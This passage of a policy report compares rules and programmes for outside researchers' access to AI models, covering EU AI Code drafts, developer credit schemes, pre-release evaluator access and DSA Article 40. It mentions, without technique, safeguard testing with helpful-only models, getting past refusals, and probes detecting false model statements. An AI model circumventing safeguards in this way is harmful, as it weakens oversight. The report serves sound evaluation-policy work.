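Measure II.4.11 listed the access that internal and external evaluation teams would receive for a signatory's own risk assessment. As necessary, they would get fine-tuning, token probabilities, high query limits, chains of thought and a version of the model without safeguards. Grey-box and white-box access would depend on a case-by-case assessment. This was more definite than "working towards" access, but signatories also had to provide the lowest level of access sufficient for rigorous evaluation. This minimum-access rule makes sense for security, since each additional person with the weights adds risk. It suits known tests better than exploratory research, which the measure also covered, because a team looking for an unknown problem cannot easily prove in advance that it needs the model's activations.

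The third draft also reversed the default for testing before release. Under Measure II.11.1, independent external evaluators would assess every systemic risk the developer had identified, unless the model was similarly safe to an existing one or safely derived from it. In response to complaints that there were too few evaluators, the drafters delayed this duty until November 2025 and let developers proceed without one if a proper search found none. They also let developers reject evaluators who would not protect confidential information. But the third draft removed the protection from retaliation that the second had given pre-release evaluators, and no later version restored it.

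### What industry asked for

Two papers in Germany's public lobby register directly criticize these measures: *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. The filer sent them to the German economy ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025 (Lobbyregister, 2025). A national ministry was a useful audience because member states sit on the AI Board, which helped assess the finished Code.

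Neither paper names its author, but the filer was almost certainly Microsoft's German subsidiary. The register's version of the project containing both papers dates from 11:55:52 on 18 December 2025. A version of Microsoft Deutschland's entry expired at the same second (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). The company had also updated its entry on 8 April, the day the second paper went out. Google's German subsidiary filed six documents under a separate project, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (Lobbyregister, 2025). The project's stated aim, a Code with workable obligations that match the Act, is too general to show Google's position on research access.

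The February paper objected that the second draft would give evaluators time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. This went far beyond existing practice, in which developers choose a few evaluators and bind them to strict security and confidentiality rules. The paper was right that "non-restrictive" was a poor word for access to a dangerous model, but it overlooked the limits in Measure 16.2, and existing practice is a weak standard for a code meant to improve it. The paper proposed relying on external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties instead. These help find flaws in a product on sale, but none requires a developer to let an outsider compare that product with its helpful-only version.

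The April paper asked the drafters to make outside assessment optional both before and after release. Its legal argument rested on Recital 114, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, which allows for internal or external testing as appropriate. The argument is serious because the Act does not plainly require outside testing, and a code that helps companies comply with a law should not quietly add requirements. But "as appropriate" can also mean that some risks call for outside testing, which is close to how the drafters read the recital when they wrote the second draft. A developer that preferred internal tests could also decline to sign the Code.

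The practical argument was that few outsiders had the expertise to assess these risks, and that there was no agreed way to tell a valid test from a bad one. This was persuasive for assessments before release, because requiring one for every systemic risk could have sent all the developers to the same handful of organisations, or produced weak reports that gave false reassurance. The third draft dealt with much of this problem through its delay and its exception for developers that looked for an assessor but could not find one. The argument is less convincing against access after release, when a poor study does not delay a launch and other researchers can criticise it. Making access optional would also have slowed the growth of the expertise the paper found lacking, because evaluators learn partly by working on frontier models.

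The same paper recommended less emphasis on grey-box and white-box access, and suggested that outsiders could contribute to tests the company runs. This would protect the weights, and an outside biologist might well improve a company's test of biological risks, but it would not give the biologist a way to check the result. More helpfully for researchers, the paper warned that formal criteria, such as a doctorate, could exclude capable people from unusual backgrounds. The third draft accepted other evidence, including three years of relevant work, but a gifted newcomer might still have failed to qualify.

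Other industry groups focused on paperwork. Twelve European digital associations called the third draft "encouraging" but still insufficient and too heavy on reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden that Code of Practice*. Their complaint is partly justified for access after release. If developers had been required to include every outside study in a Model Report, the AI Office might have received many weak studies along with the few that mattered. The drafters had already responded by allowing developers to report consolidated results instead.

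### The case for outside assessment by default

Civil society groups pushed in the other direction. In its German lobby register entry, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex* (Lobbyregister, 2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, called for the Code to require testing by qualified and independent third parties. The drafters also recorded that some stakeholders strongly favoured mandatory outside testing before release.

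The best reason for making outside assessment the default is that developers must then justify leaving outsiders out. Under the second draft, a developer could do without them if it considered its own experts good enough and its model no riskier than others. Under the third, it would have to involve them unless it showed that an exemption applied. This is an improvement, because a company is poorly placed to judge the gaps in its own expertise. However, the change doesn't make the evaluators independent, because the developer still selects them. It also does little for researchers with their own questions, who need access after release and the freedom to publish.

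Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, thought even the third draft left the role of outside evaluation unclear. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, he warned that large American technology companies had influenced the project and that it could merely legitimise existing practices. The record on research access only partly supports this warning. The drafters gave up non-restrictive access after objections like those in the February paper, but they kept the duty that the April paper proposed making optional. Microsoft later signed the Code with that duty in it.

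### What the final text changed

The final Safety and Security chapter moved post-release access into Measure 3.5, on monitoring, and improved it in some respects. Evaluators gained access to the chains of thought of both the version on sale and the one with the fewest safeguards. Free access no longer depended on the research being non-commercial, so a specialist testing firm could qualify as well as a university. The condition on user data became a little easier to meet, because it now forbids breaches of EU law instead of requiring each user's explicit consent. The safe harbour's new fifth condition, on public safety, is reasonable for people who may be handling a helpful-only model, although a developer and a cyber researcher could disagree about which experiments are too dangerous.

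The most damaging change for researchers was the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. In the second and third drafts, developers could use a model's similarity to an existing one to avoid only outside assessment before release. The final text extended the exemption to access after release, where it is harder to justify because adding a small model to an existing API programme costs much less than repeating a full assessment. Developers also no longer need evaluators' permission to analyse the evaluators' test results. This helps developers fix flaws sooner, but it may reveal a team's unpublished methods to the company it is studying. Unlike the second and third drafts, the final text has no notes explaining its changes, so it is hard to tell whose arguments led to them.

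The second draft's indicator allowed publication to be delayed by up to 60 days. The third draft cut this limit to 30 days, and the final Code raised it to 30 business days, which is 42 calendar days if no public holidays intervene. For the university team that reported its flaw on 8 February 2027, the notice period would have ended on 9 April under the second draft and on 10 March under the third. Under the final Code, it ends on 22 March. The third draft allowed a longer delay only if publication would significantly increase systemic risk, but the final Code does not restrict longer delays to that reason.

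| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for granting access | 30 days (indicator) | None | None | Lost |
| Version with fewer safeguards | Not promised | Promised | Promised, if one exists | Strengthened |
| Chains of thought after release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Promised, if available | Strengthened |
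| Cost of access after release | Not specified | Free credits for non-commercial research | Free | Strengthened |
| Exemption for similar models after release | None | None | Yes | Weakened |
| Safe harbour after release | Yes, with few details | Yes, four conditions | Yes, five conditions | Kept and clarified |
| Protection from retaliation before release | Yes | None | None | Lost |
| Grey-box and white-box access for risk assessment | A goal to work towards | Where necessary | Where appropriate | Strengthened |
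| Normal limit on publication delay, in calendar days | 60 (indicator) | 30 | About 42 | Better than December, worse than March |
| Findings after release in the Model Report | Required | Consolidated results, optional | Not required | Lost |
| Bug bounties | Encouraged, with an indicator | One example of monitoring | One example of monitoring | Weakened |

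## What developers offer researchers in practice

Some developers gave researchers access to their models well before the Code existed. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, selected researchers could use Claude from 2022, before it went on sale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now all run programmes that outsiders can apply to. These programmes mostly pay for the use of models that anyone can buy, while the companies give deeper access to a few evaluators they choose.

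### Free credits for public models

The terms below come from OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* and Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*. Google's terms date from October 2025, but the company was still advertising the programme in June 2026, according to a copy of its page that Tech Dev Notes (2026) published.

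| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | Researcher Access Program | External Researcher Access Program | Gemini Academic Program |
| Who may apply | Members of universities, other research organisations and research non-profits | AI safety and alignment researchers | Academics, including doctoral students |
| Topics | Responsible deployment, risks and effects on society | Safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority | Any science, with some preferred areas |
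| Grant | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for a year | $1,000 in API credits, rarely more | API credits and higher rate limits, amount not stated |
| Review | Every three months | First Monday of each month | Monthly |
| Models | Any public model | Standard public models, without fine-tuning | Models in the Gemini API |
| Main restriction | Usage policies apply | Usage policy applies | Google can withdraw access at its discretion |

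A $1,000 grant pays for much more research in some fields than in others. If a model costs two cents to assess a job application, the grant pays for 50,000 assessments, which is plenty for a study of dialect bias. If one attempt to break into a simulated company network costs $100, the grant pays for ten attempts, too few to tell a success rate of 10% from one of 30%. Researchers can also look for funding elsewhere. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), for example, offered up to $10 million from the company and its partners for outside projects. But more funding does not get researchers a helpful-only version of a model if the developer does not sell one.

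The grants also don't support all the research the companies invite. In its call for applications, OpenAI asks how models work "mechanistically" and whether researchers can identify the concepts a model uses. Researchers usually answer such questions by examining activations, which API credits don't give them access to. Google came closer to meeting this need. As of October 2025, it advertised fine-tuning and token probabilities to researchers, both of which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box access.

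None of the three companies' programme descriptions gives the number of grants or the share of applicants who succeed. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, sometimes thousands in a single week, and reviews them monthly. It does not reply to applicants it rejects, so they never learn whether the reason was their topic, their method or the number of competitors.

The dialect team from the earlier example fits OpenAI's interest in fairness and Google's in evaluation, but Anthropic would probably turn the team down because it reserves its research credits for safety and alignment. If the team applied to OpenAI on 4 January 2027, OpenAI would review the application in March and issue any credits in April or May, four to six weeks after finishing that round. The second draft of the Code had suggested 30 days for granting access.

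The team studying cyberattacks would have a suitable topic, but its method would be a problem because it needs to ask for attack programs hundreds of times, and both OpenAI and Anthropic hold grant recipients to the same usage policies as customers. Anthropic warns that its enforcement staff will act when an organisation's prompts reach the normal thresholds for violations. OpenAI lets a suspended researcher appeal, but by then the experiment has stopped. Neither programme offers a helpful-only version of its models for comparison.

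Anthropic has a good reason not to exempt everyone who receives credits, because with thousands of applicants a month it could easily exempt a criminal posing as a researcher. Instead, people who test safeguards can ask an Anthropic employee they already work closely with to seek an exemption for them, which favours researchers with contacts inside the company. Those who specialise in defeating safeguards can also apply to its bug bounty. The bounty rewards people for finding flaws, so it suits the cyber team's discovery but not a study of, say, why some safeguards fail more often in long conversations.

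### Larger programmes for science done with models

OpenAI is much more generous to scientists who want to use its models as research tools. In July 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which offers free use of its frontier models in ChatGPT. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (OpenAI, 2026) set a target of 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Applicants had to work at selected research universities or institutes and describe their research and how they planned to use AI in it. The programme is part of OpenAI's commitment of more than $250 million to outside science.

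By 10 August OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 researchers, for the first 10,000 places, so it decided to hold a lottery among eligible applicants. In November it doubled the target to 200,000 researchers and announced 50,000 new grants on a first-come, first-served basis, according to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. Each grant covers the recipient and up to two collaborators.

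A developer has less room to favour projects it likes when it allocates access by lottery or queue than when it reviews applications against its own research priorities. Either method could also work for research on models, at least where access carries little security risk. But the programme's ChatGPT subscriptions are of limited use to people who study models, because a subscription is a poor way to submit thousands of carefully controlled prompts. Anthropic's AI for Science Program gives scientists API credits instead, with a particular focus on biology.

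### Published criteria for evaluators

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to publish suitable criteria for judging applications from outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published criteria for their credit programmes. OpenAI checks that a proposal fits its research priorities and that the applicant and institution are genuine. Google requires an academic affiliation. Anthropic looks for high-priority safety topics but reserves the right to reject submissions "for any reason", which makes its stated criteria much less informative.

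These programmes cannot satisfy Measure 3.5 on their own. None of their descriptions mentions the Code, and none of the programmes offers full chains of thought or a helpful-only version. A $1,000 limit may also be less than the "adequate" free access the Code requires, especially for costly cyber tests. The Code protects evaluators who keep to its five conditions, but OpenAI and Anthropic make no exception to their usage policies for people who receive credits.

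A signatory can publish its criteria elsewhere, most obviously in the framework that explains how it manages systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "consultation with internal and external experts" among the sources for its risk assessments, and OpenAI's summary of the framework lists "external expert input" as one of its subjects. This is weaker than a promise of access, because a company can consult an expert it already knows, on a question it has chosen, without letting that person use the model.

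OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, describes how the company was preparing for the AI Act. OpenAI cites its network of outside testers, its work with the American and British government institutes, and the framework, which it says explains how its practices align with the Code. The post gives no criteria for choosing evaluators and no instructions for applying.

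In December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as "our compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". SB 53 is a Californian law on catastrophic risks from AI. It gives independent researchers no right of access, so a company could comply without publishing any criteria for admitting them. The Code is stricter on this point.

The credit programmes therefore do not establish that a signatory complies, but they do not prove a breach either, since the criteria may be in another document. Each signatory could easily remove the doubt by stating on its research programme's page whether researchers can use that programme to apply under Measure 3.5 and, if not, where they should apply.

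### Deeper access for chosen evaluators

Companies give more to the evaluators they invite to test a model before release. The Future of Life Institute compared this access at eight companies in November 2025, using Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the Code as its yardstick. It drew on company documents and on companies' answers to a survey. The results for the five companies with information were:

| Company and model | Deepest access | Longest test period | Publication of findings |
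|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Versions from before release, through an API | Not stated | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model | More than two weeks, up to three | After company review; no approval needed for independent tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Black-box access with safety filters off | More than three weeks, up to five | Company staff assess the results and write internal reports |
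| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model | More than five weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model, without query limits | Not stated | No company approval needed after release |

The institute found no such information for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

None of the companies reported giving evaluators a model's activations or gradients. Several also fell short of the lowest level of access that Charnock and colleagues propose, which requires at least 20 business days with a helpful-only version of the model, meaning one without refusal training. OpenAI provided a helpful-only version, but for less than 20 business days. Google may have provided enough time but did not remove the model's refusal training. Anthropic's evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

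xAI's answers look the best on model and time together, but they are also among the hardest to check. The company did not name its evaluators, so nobody can ask them whether they had what it reported. Google did not name its testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro either, though in December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) identified Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among those that had tested Gemini 3. Z.ai's evaluators had the most freedom from the company, but the one it named, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, answers to a Chinese government ministry.

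The timing of a test also limits what it can prevent. OpenAI's outside evaluators finished testing GPT-5 only after the company had deployed it widely among its own staff, so their results could inform the public release but not the decision to use the model internally. xAI and Z.ai reported that outside tests had finished before internal deployment.

Independent researchers cannot simply apply for access to non-public models. Anthropic reserves its own for "a very limited number" of testing partnerships, which it keeps separate from its credit programme. OpenAI announced a pilot for evaluators inside the company in November 2026, but *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) reported that it appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised.

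### What the transparency scores measure

Two academic projects score companies on their public disclosures. Neither directly measures research access, though people could easily mistake a high score for good access.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed 16 companies against 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on eight commitments the companies had signed on AI safety, security and public trust. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, gave enough evidence that it had met the indicator. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%.

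Because the method counts only public evidence, a company can score low either because it did little or because it disclosed little. The companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 11 may have had good security that they chose not to describe. The indicators cover outside testing and rewards for reporting flaws, but not whether a researcher with an independent question can get access. OpenAI's 83.3% is therefore almost no evidence of the quality of its Researcher Access Program.

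Wang and colleagues recommend that developers' commitments be precise and publicly verifiable. Measure 3.5 is imprecise because it leaves "adequate" undefined. It is partly verifiable, since the public can check whether a signatory has published its criteria, but not how many applicants it has accepted.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses a similar method to score what developers disclose about their models. For each indicator, researchers at the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) compare the developer's disclosure with a fixed requirement and award one point or none. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out, but none for the amount of training data, which the company treats as proprietary. Anthropic scored on three of the first 18 indicators, which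 all concern training data.

Such information can help researchers interpret their results, but the index must use the same general questions for every company. One indicator covers the percentage of training text in each language that makes up at least 1% of the total. Anthropic did not disclose this. If it had, the dialect team might have learned how much German was in the training text, but probably nothing about Bavarian, which would fall below the threshold. The team would still need to test the model or ask the developer a more specific question.

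### Open weights as a substitute

Researchers can avoid most of these restrictions by studying a model with open weights. They can read its activations, calculate its gradients and fine-tune it to remove its refusals without a developer's approval. No company can close their account halfway through an experiment or delay their paper. They can also keep the exact version they used, so another team can repeat the work years later.

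Large models still need expensive hardware, which many university groups don't have. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project at Northeastern University, helps by running large open-weight models on shared machines. A researcher writes a short program that reads or changes a model's activations and sends it to the service, which runs it and returns the results. A doctoral student can therefore do white-box experiments on a model too large to run on their laptop.

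Anthropic pays and mentors safety researchers for four months through its Fellows Program, during which they mainly use open-source models and public APIs. More than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers. This is good evidence that researchers can do worthwhile safety work without access to the internals of a closed model, although the fellows also have mentors who know those models well.

Open weights are most useful for developing methods. If a team trains a probe that detects false statements in an open model, it can publish its procedure, and the developer of a closed model can try the same procedure there. But the team cannot apply its own probe to the closed model, because it cannot see that model's activations and because two models rarely represent information in the same way. Someone with white-box access has to train and test a new probe. If only the developer has that access,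 outsiders depend on the developer to report whether the probe worked.

Questions about a particular product are harder to answer with a substitute. Researchers cannot infer how often Claude or GPT rejects Bavarian applicants from how often an open model does, because the companies trained their models on different data. A closed product also has filters and monitoring around the model that a downloaded model lacks. The cyber team could find a way past an open model's refusals and then try it on the closed product through a paid account, but the team would again be subject to the usage policy.

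The most capable closed models are also some months ahead of the best open ones. If an open model fails to write a working attack, a closed model that is better at programming may still succeed. By the time an open model catches up, customers may have used the closed one for months, and the developer may have replaced it. Open weights are therefore least useful for studying the abilities that appear first in frontier models, and those abilities are the main concern of Measure 3.5.

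A developer could offer a service like the National Deep Inference Fabric for its closed models. The developer would need to limit what researchers' programs could return, because enough activations could help someone reconstruct part of the model. Researchers would need to know those limits before designing their experiments.

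## Researcher access to platform data under EU rules

Social media companies used to set their own terms for giving researchers data and could end their programmes at any time, much as AI developers now can with the credits they give researchers. The EU tried to improve on this with a voluntary code in 2022, then made access a legal duty for the largest platforms and search engines. This duty will also apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

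### The 2022 disinformation code

In June 2022, 34 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter (now X), signed a strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation. Each chose which of the 44 commitments to accept. Under the commitments on research, companies promised automated access to public or anonymised data, for example through an API. For more sensitive data, they promised to fund an independent body that would vet researchers and their proposals, so that companies would not choose who studied them. They also promised to support good-faith research into disinformation on their services.

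Under the code, large platforms had to report on their progress every six months, including how many applications for access to public data they had received, accepted and rejected, and how long they took to reply. The AI Code of Practice requires no such figures on applications from researchers under Measure 3.5.

When the first reports appeared in February 2023, the Commission criticised Twitter's report for lacking data. That month Twitter also announced that it would end the free API access many academics relied on, and in May it withdrew from the code. Because the code was voluntary, the Commission could not punish Twitter for leaving.

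In July 2025 the disinformation code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. It kept the research commitments, and companies can still choose which commitments to sign. Google, for example, dropped those on fact-checking before the change. But independent auditors now check every year whether the largest platforms keep the commitments they have signed. The Commission can also consider an unexplained refusal to join when it judges whether a platform has complied with the DSA. Like the AI Code, the disinformation code is therefore more binding than a promise but less binding than a law. The difference for researchers is that the DSA itself requires platforms to give them access, whether or not the platforms have signed the code.

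### How Article 40 works

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, these companies must share data with researchers who study systemic risks. The DSA uses "systemic risk" more broadly than the AI Act does. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public security, public health and children among these risks.

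Researchers who want data that anyone can see on the platform apply to the company. Those who want internal data need a regulator's approval. Suppose a university team in Vienna wants to know whether a video platform recommends more dieting videos to teenagers who have already watched one. The videos are public, but the record of who received which recommendation is not, so the team needs internal data. It would get the data as follows:

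1. The team applies through an online portal. It must show that it belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. It must disclose its funding, promise to publish its results free of charge, and explain why it needs this data for this length of time.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides within 80 working days, or about four months. For Meta, TikTok, X and several others this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The team can apply through the Austrian regulator, which gives an opinion, but the Irish one still makes the decision.
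3. If the regulator approves, team members become "vetted researchers" for this project. The regulator then sends the platform a formal request with a date for providing access.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it does not have the data, or if sharing it would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose.
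5. The regulator accepts or rejects the proposal within another 15 days. A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation.

The fourth step makes it hard for a company to refuse a request simply by claiming a trade secret. If the video platform did not want to hand over viewing histories, for example, it might offer a secure computer on which the team could analyse them without taking copies. The regulator would then decide whether this was good enough for the research.

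Researchers had to wait for this procedure because Article 40 left many details to further legislation. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) supplied them and took effect on 29 October 2025. It covers internal data such as the information a platform uses to personalise recommendations, the results of tests on new features, and records of content moderation. Because outsiders often don't know what data to ask for, the regulation requires platforms to publish an overview of what they hold. This overview is part of the information that companies and authorities must make public to support requests (van de Kerkhof, 2025, *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*).

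The route to public data is older and has lighter entry conditions. It has applied since 2023. Researchers do not need to belong to a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what they need. The company handles applications itself and must provide access "without undue delay". This resembles Measure 3.5 of the AI Code, where the developer also judges the applicants.

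Few researchers have used the newer route so far. By 19 May 2026, almost seven months after it opened, national regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media platforms, according to the European Commission (2026). The figure does not show how many teams have received data. Interest is probably much greater than this number suggests, since 116 researchers answered a survey about their needs that Ireland's regulator describes in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Legal, technical and organisational barriers are holding back research under Article 40, according to researchers in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025). A small team may not have a lawyer to write the data protection plan or a secure server to hold the data.

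### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The other two breaches were misleading blue checkmarks and an inadequate advertising archive (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

The Commission's decision to fine X became public in January 2026, when Republicans in the US House of Representatives published a partly redacted copy as evidence of European censorship. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) uses the decision to reconstruct how X treated researchers who applied for data. For five months after the duty to provide access took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X told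 the Commission that three employees worked on applications, all part-time. It often asked an applicant for more information about one point, then rejected the application because of another. It sometimes took more than a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks.

X could not plausibly argue that the data was too sensitive to share. It gave approved researchers access equivalent to a package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month, and it steered rejected applicants towards its paid options.

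The Commission also settled several questions about what the law requires. X may not charge researchers for access to public data or reject them because they have no institutional affiliation or live outside the EU. It also may not limit them to studying the design of its service, because how people use the service matters too. Researchers can collect posts about elections around the world if the comparison helps explain a risk to elections in the EU. The Commission also expressly accepted exploratory studies.

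Its ruling on scraping, the automated collection of public web pages, goes further by barring X from using its terms of service to forbid scraping by researchers who meet the conditions of Article 40. These researchers do not have to ask first. X might still detect and block them, and they would then have to show that they qualify. This safe harbour is limited, but unlike the AI Code's, it clearly covers researchers the company has never given access.

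On 15 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct its breaches of the Digital Services Act (DSA) and gave it six months to carry the plan out. X must give researchers free API access, improve its screening and process applications faster, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. However, the national regulators' joint board found the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026).

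X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had applied to support X's case, and the Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X after the US backs*, 2026). If X wins, the Commission's reading of Article 40 may lose much of its force, even though other platforms are not part of the case.

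Researchers still have no clear remedy when a platform refuses them access. Marsh and Seiling note that the decision does not explain how to challenge an unfounded refusal, and Peers points out that the courts have not yet clarified whether individuals can sue platforms for breaking the DSA. The Commission can punish a company for treating hundreds of applicants badly, but this does little to help a doctoral student whose funding ends next year.

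### The cases against Meta and TikTok

In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. It said their procedures and tools were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The companies can respond to the findings, and the Commission can fine them only if it confirms a breach. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

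Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, reported that Meta's case was still unresolved on 30 November 2026. That day, the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta that ended another part of its investigation. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes simpler ways for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, but the commitments do nothing for researchers. According to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, the Commission is also still investigating Meta's lack of an effective tool for outsiders to follow elections and public debate in real time. In August 2024, Meta had closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers and journalists had used for this.

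TikTok's December 2025 settlement on advertising transparency did not cover the findings on research access. A settlement can help researchers if it covers research access. The Commission counts commitments from the shopping platform AliExpress among its actions on research-related duties, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*. Settling is usually faster than a contested decision, but the company helps write the terms.

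### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It is the first AI chatbot in the DSA's strictest tier, though Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, which also produce AI answers, have been in that tier since 2023. ChatGPT had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). The Commission classed it as a search engine because it can answer users' questions by searching the web, among other methods, according to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, including those in Article 40 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

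This could help the dialect team from the earlier example. The DSA covers harm to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, so the team would not have to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, as it would under the AI Code. The team could ask for anonymised data on how often people use ChatGPT to compare job applicants and what it recommends. Access to the model would not show how often people use it this way, because a model's weights hold no record of who uses it or why. However, the data would cover only ChatGPT, and not employers that screen applicants with the same model through OpenAI's API, which is a different service.

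The route to public data may be less useful, because most conversations with ChatGPT are private. It is unclear whether ChatGPT's answer to a researcher's own question counts as publicly accessible data. If it does, the reasoning in the X decision suggests that OpenAI could not forbid eligible researchers from collecting answers automatically. OpenAI could reply that each answer is newly generated and costs money to produce, whereas a post on X already exists.

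Article 40 is unlikely to give researchers access to the model itself. It entitles them to data, and the examples in the delegated regulation concern users, content and the running of a service. If a team asked for ChatGPT's weights, OpenAI would have strong grounds to object, citing security and trade secrets. Regulators can demand explanations of how a service's algorithms work, but researchers cannot.

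### What carries over to AI models

| | DSA: internal data | DSA: public data | AI Code: Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges applications | National regulator | Platform | Developer |
| Who can apply | Researchers at research organisations | Researchers with or without an institution | Independent external evaluators |
| What they receive | Records the platform holds | Data visible on the platform | Use of the model, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards |
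| Deadline for a decision | 80 working days | No undue delay | None |
| If the company objects | It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides | The researcher has no clear way to appeal | The developer decides |

The most useful part of Article 40 for AI is how it handles objections. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that refused to share a model's activations would have to offer an alternative, such as running the researcher's probe on its own servers and returning the results. An outside authority would then judge whether the offer was sufficient. Measure 3.5 lets the developer decide both what to offer and whether it is sufficient. The AI Office could judge these offers instead, but its small evaluation unit would need more people who understand the experiments.

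Letting a regulator choose the researchers also has drawbacks. Four months is a long wait for a team that wants to test a model already on sale, and a strict requirement of independence from commercial interests could exclude specialist testing firms, which the AI Code allows. A faster process for black-box access and a regulator's review for deeper access would fit the risks better. Article 40 already separates public from internal data in a similar way.

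Platform data and models pose quite different risks. Platform data describes people, so the main danger is to their privacy. Removing names or keeping the data on a secure computer can reduce that danger. A researcher who tests a model usually writes the prompts, so there may be no user data to protect. But a model can produce something new and harmful. For example, a leaked helpful-only model might write an attack program. Secure computers help here too, but the developer also has to control what researchers do with the model and what they take away.

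Platform data and model access also differ in cost. Once a platform has prepared a dataset, a second team can use it at little extra expense, but each experiment on a model uses additional computing power. A right to free model access therefore needs either a limit or someone to pay for it. The X decision forbids charging for public data, but it does not establish how many thousands of dollars' worth of queries a model developer should provide for free.

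Slow enforcement would do more damage to research on AI models than to research on platforms. X's duty to share public data began in August 2023, and the deadline for correcting its breaches falls almost three and a half years later. Posts from 2023 will still be useful to someone studying that year's elections, but a frontier model from 2023 is long out of date, and its developer may have stopped running it. A researcher who won access after a similar dispute might therefore have nothing left to test.

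## Legal protection for outside testers in the United States

In the X case, the European Commission limited how a large platform can use its terms of service against researchers. No American law does the same for people who test AI models without the developer's invitation. These testers rely mostly on companies' voluntary promises and on a federal prosecution policy that covers only part of their work.

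### What an uninvited tester risks

Suppose the team that studies cyberattacks works at an American university and tests a model through an ordinary paid account. The team's hundreds of requests for attack programs break the developer's usage policy, and the most likely consequence is that the developer closes the account. The terms of service may let the developer do this without giving a reason or hearing an appeal, and the team's members may also lose access to the model for their other projects.

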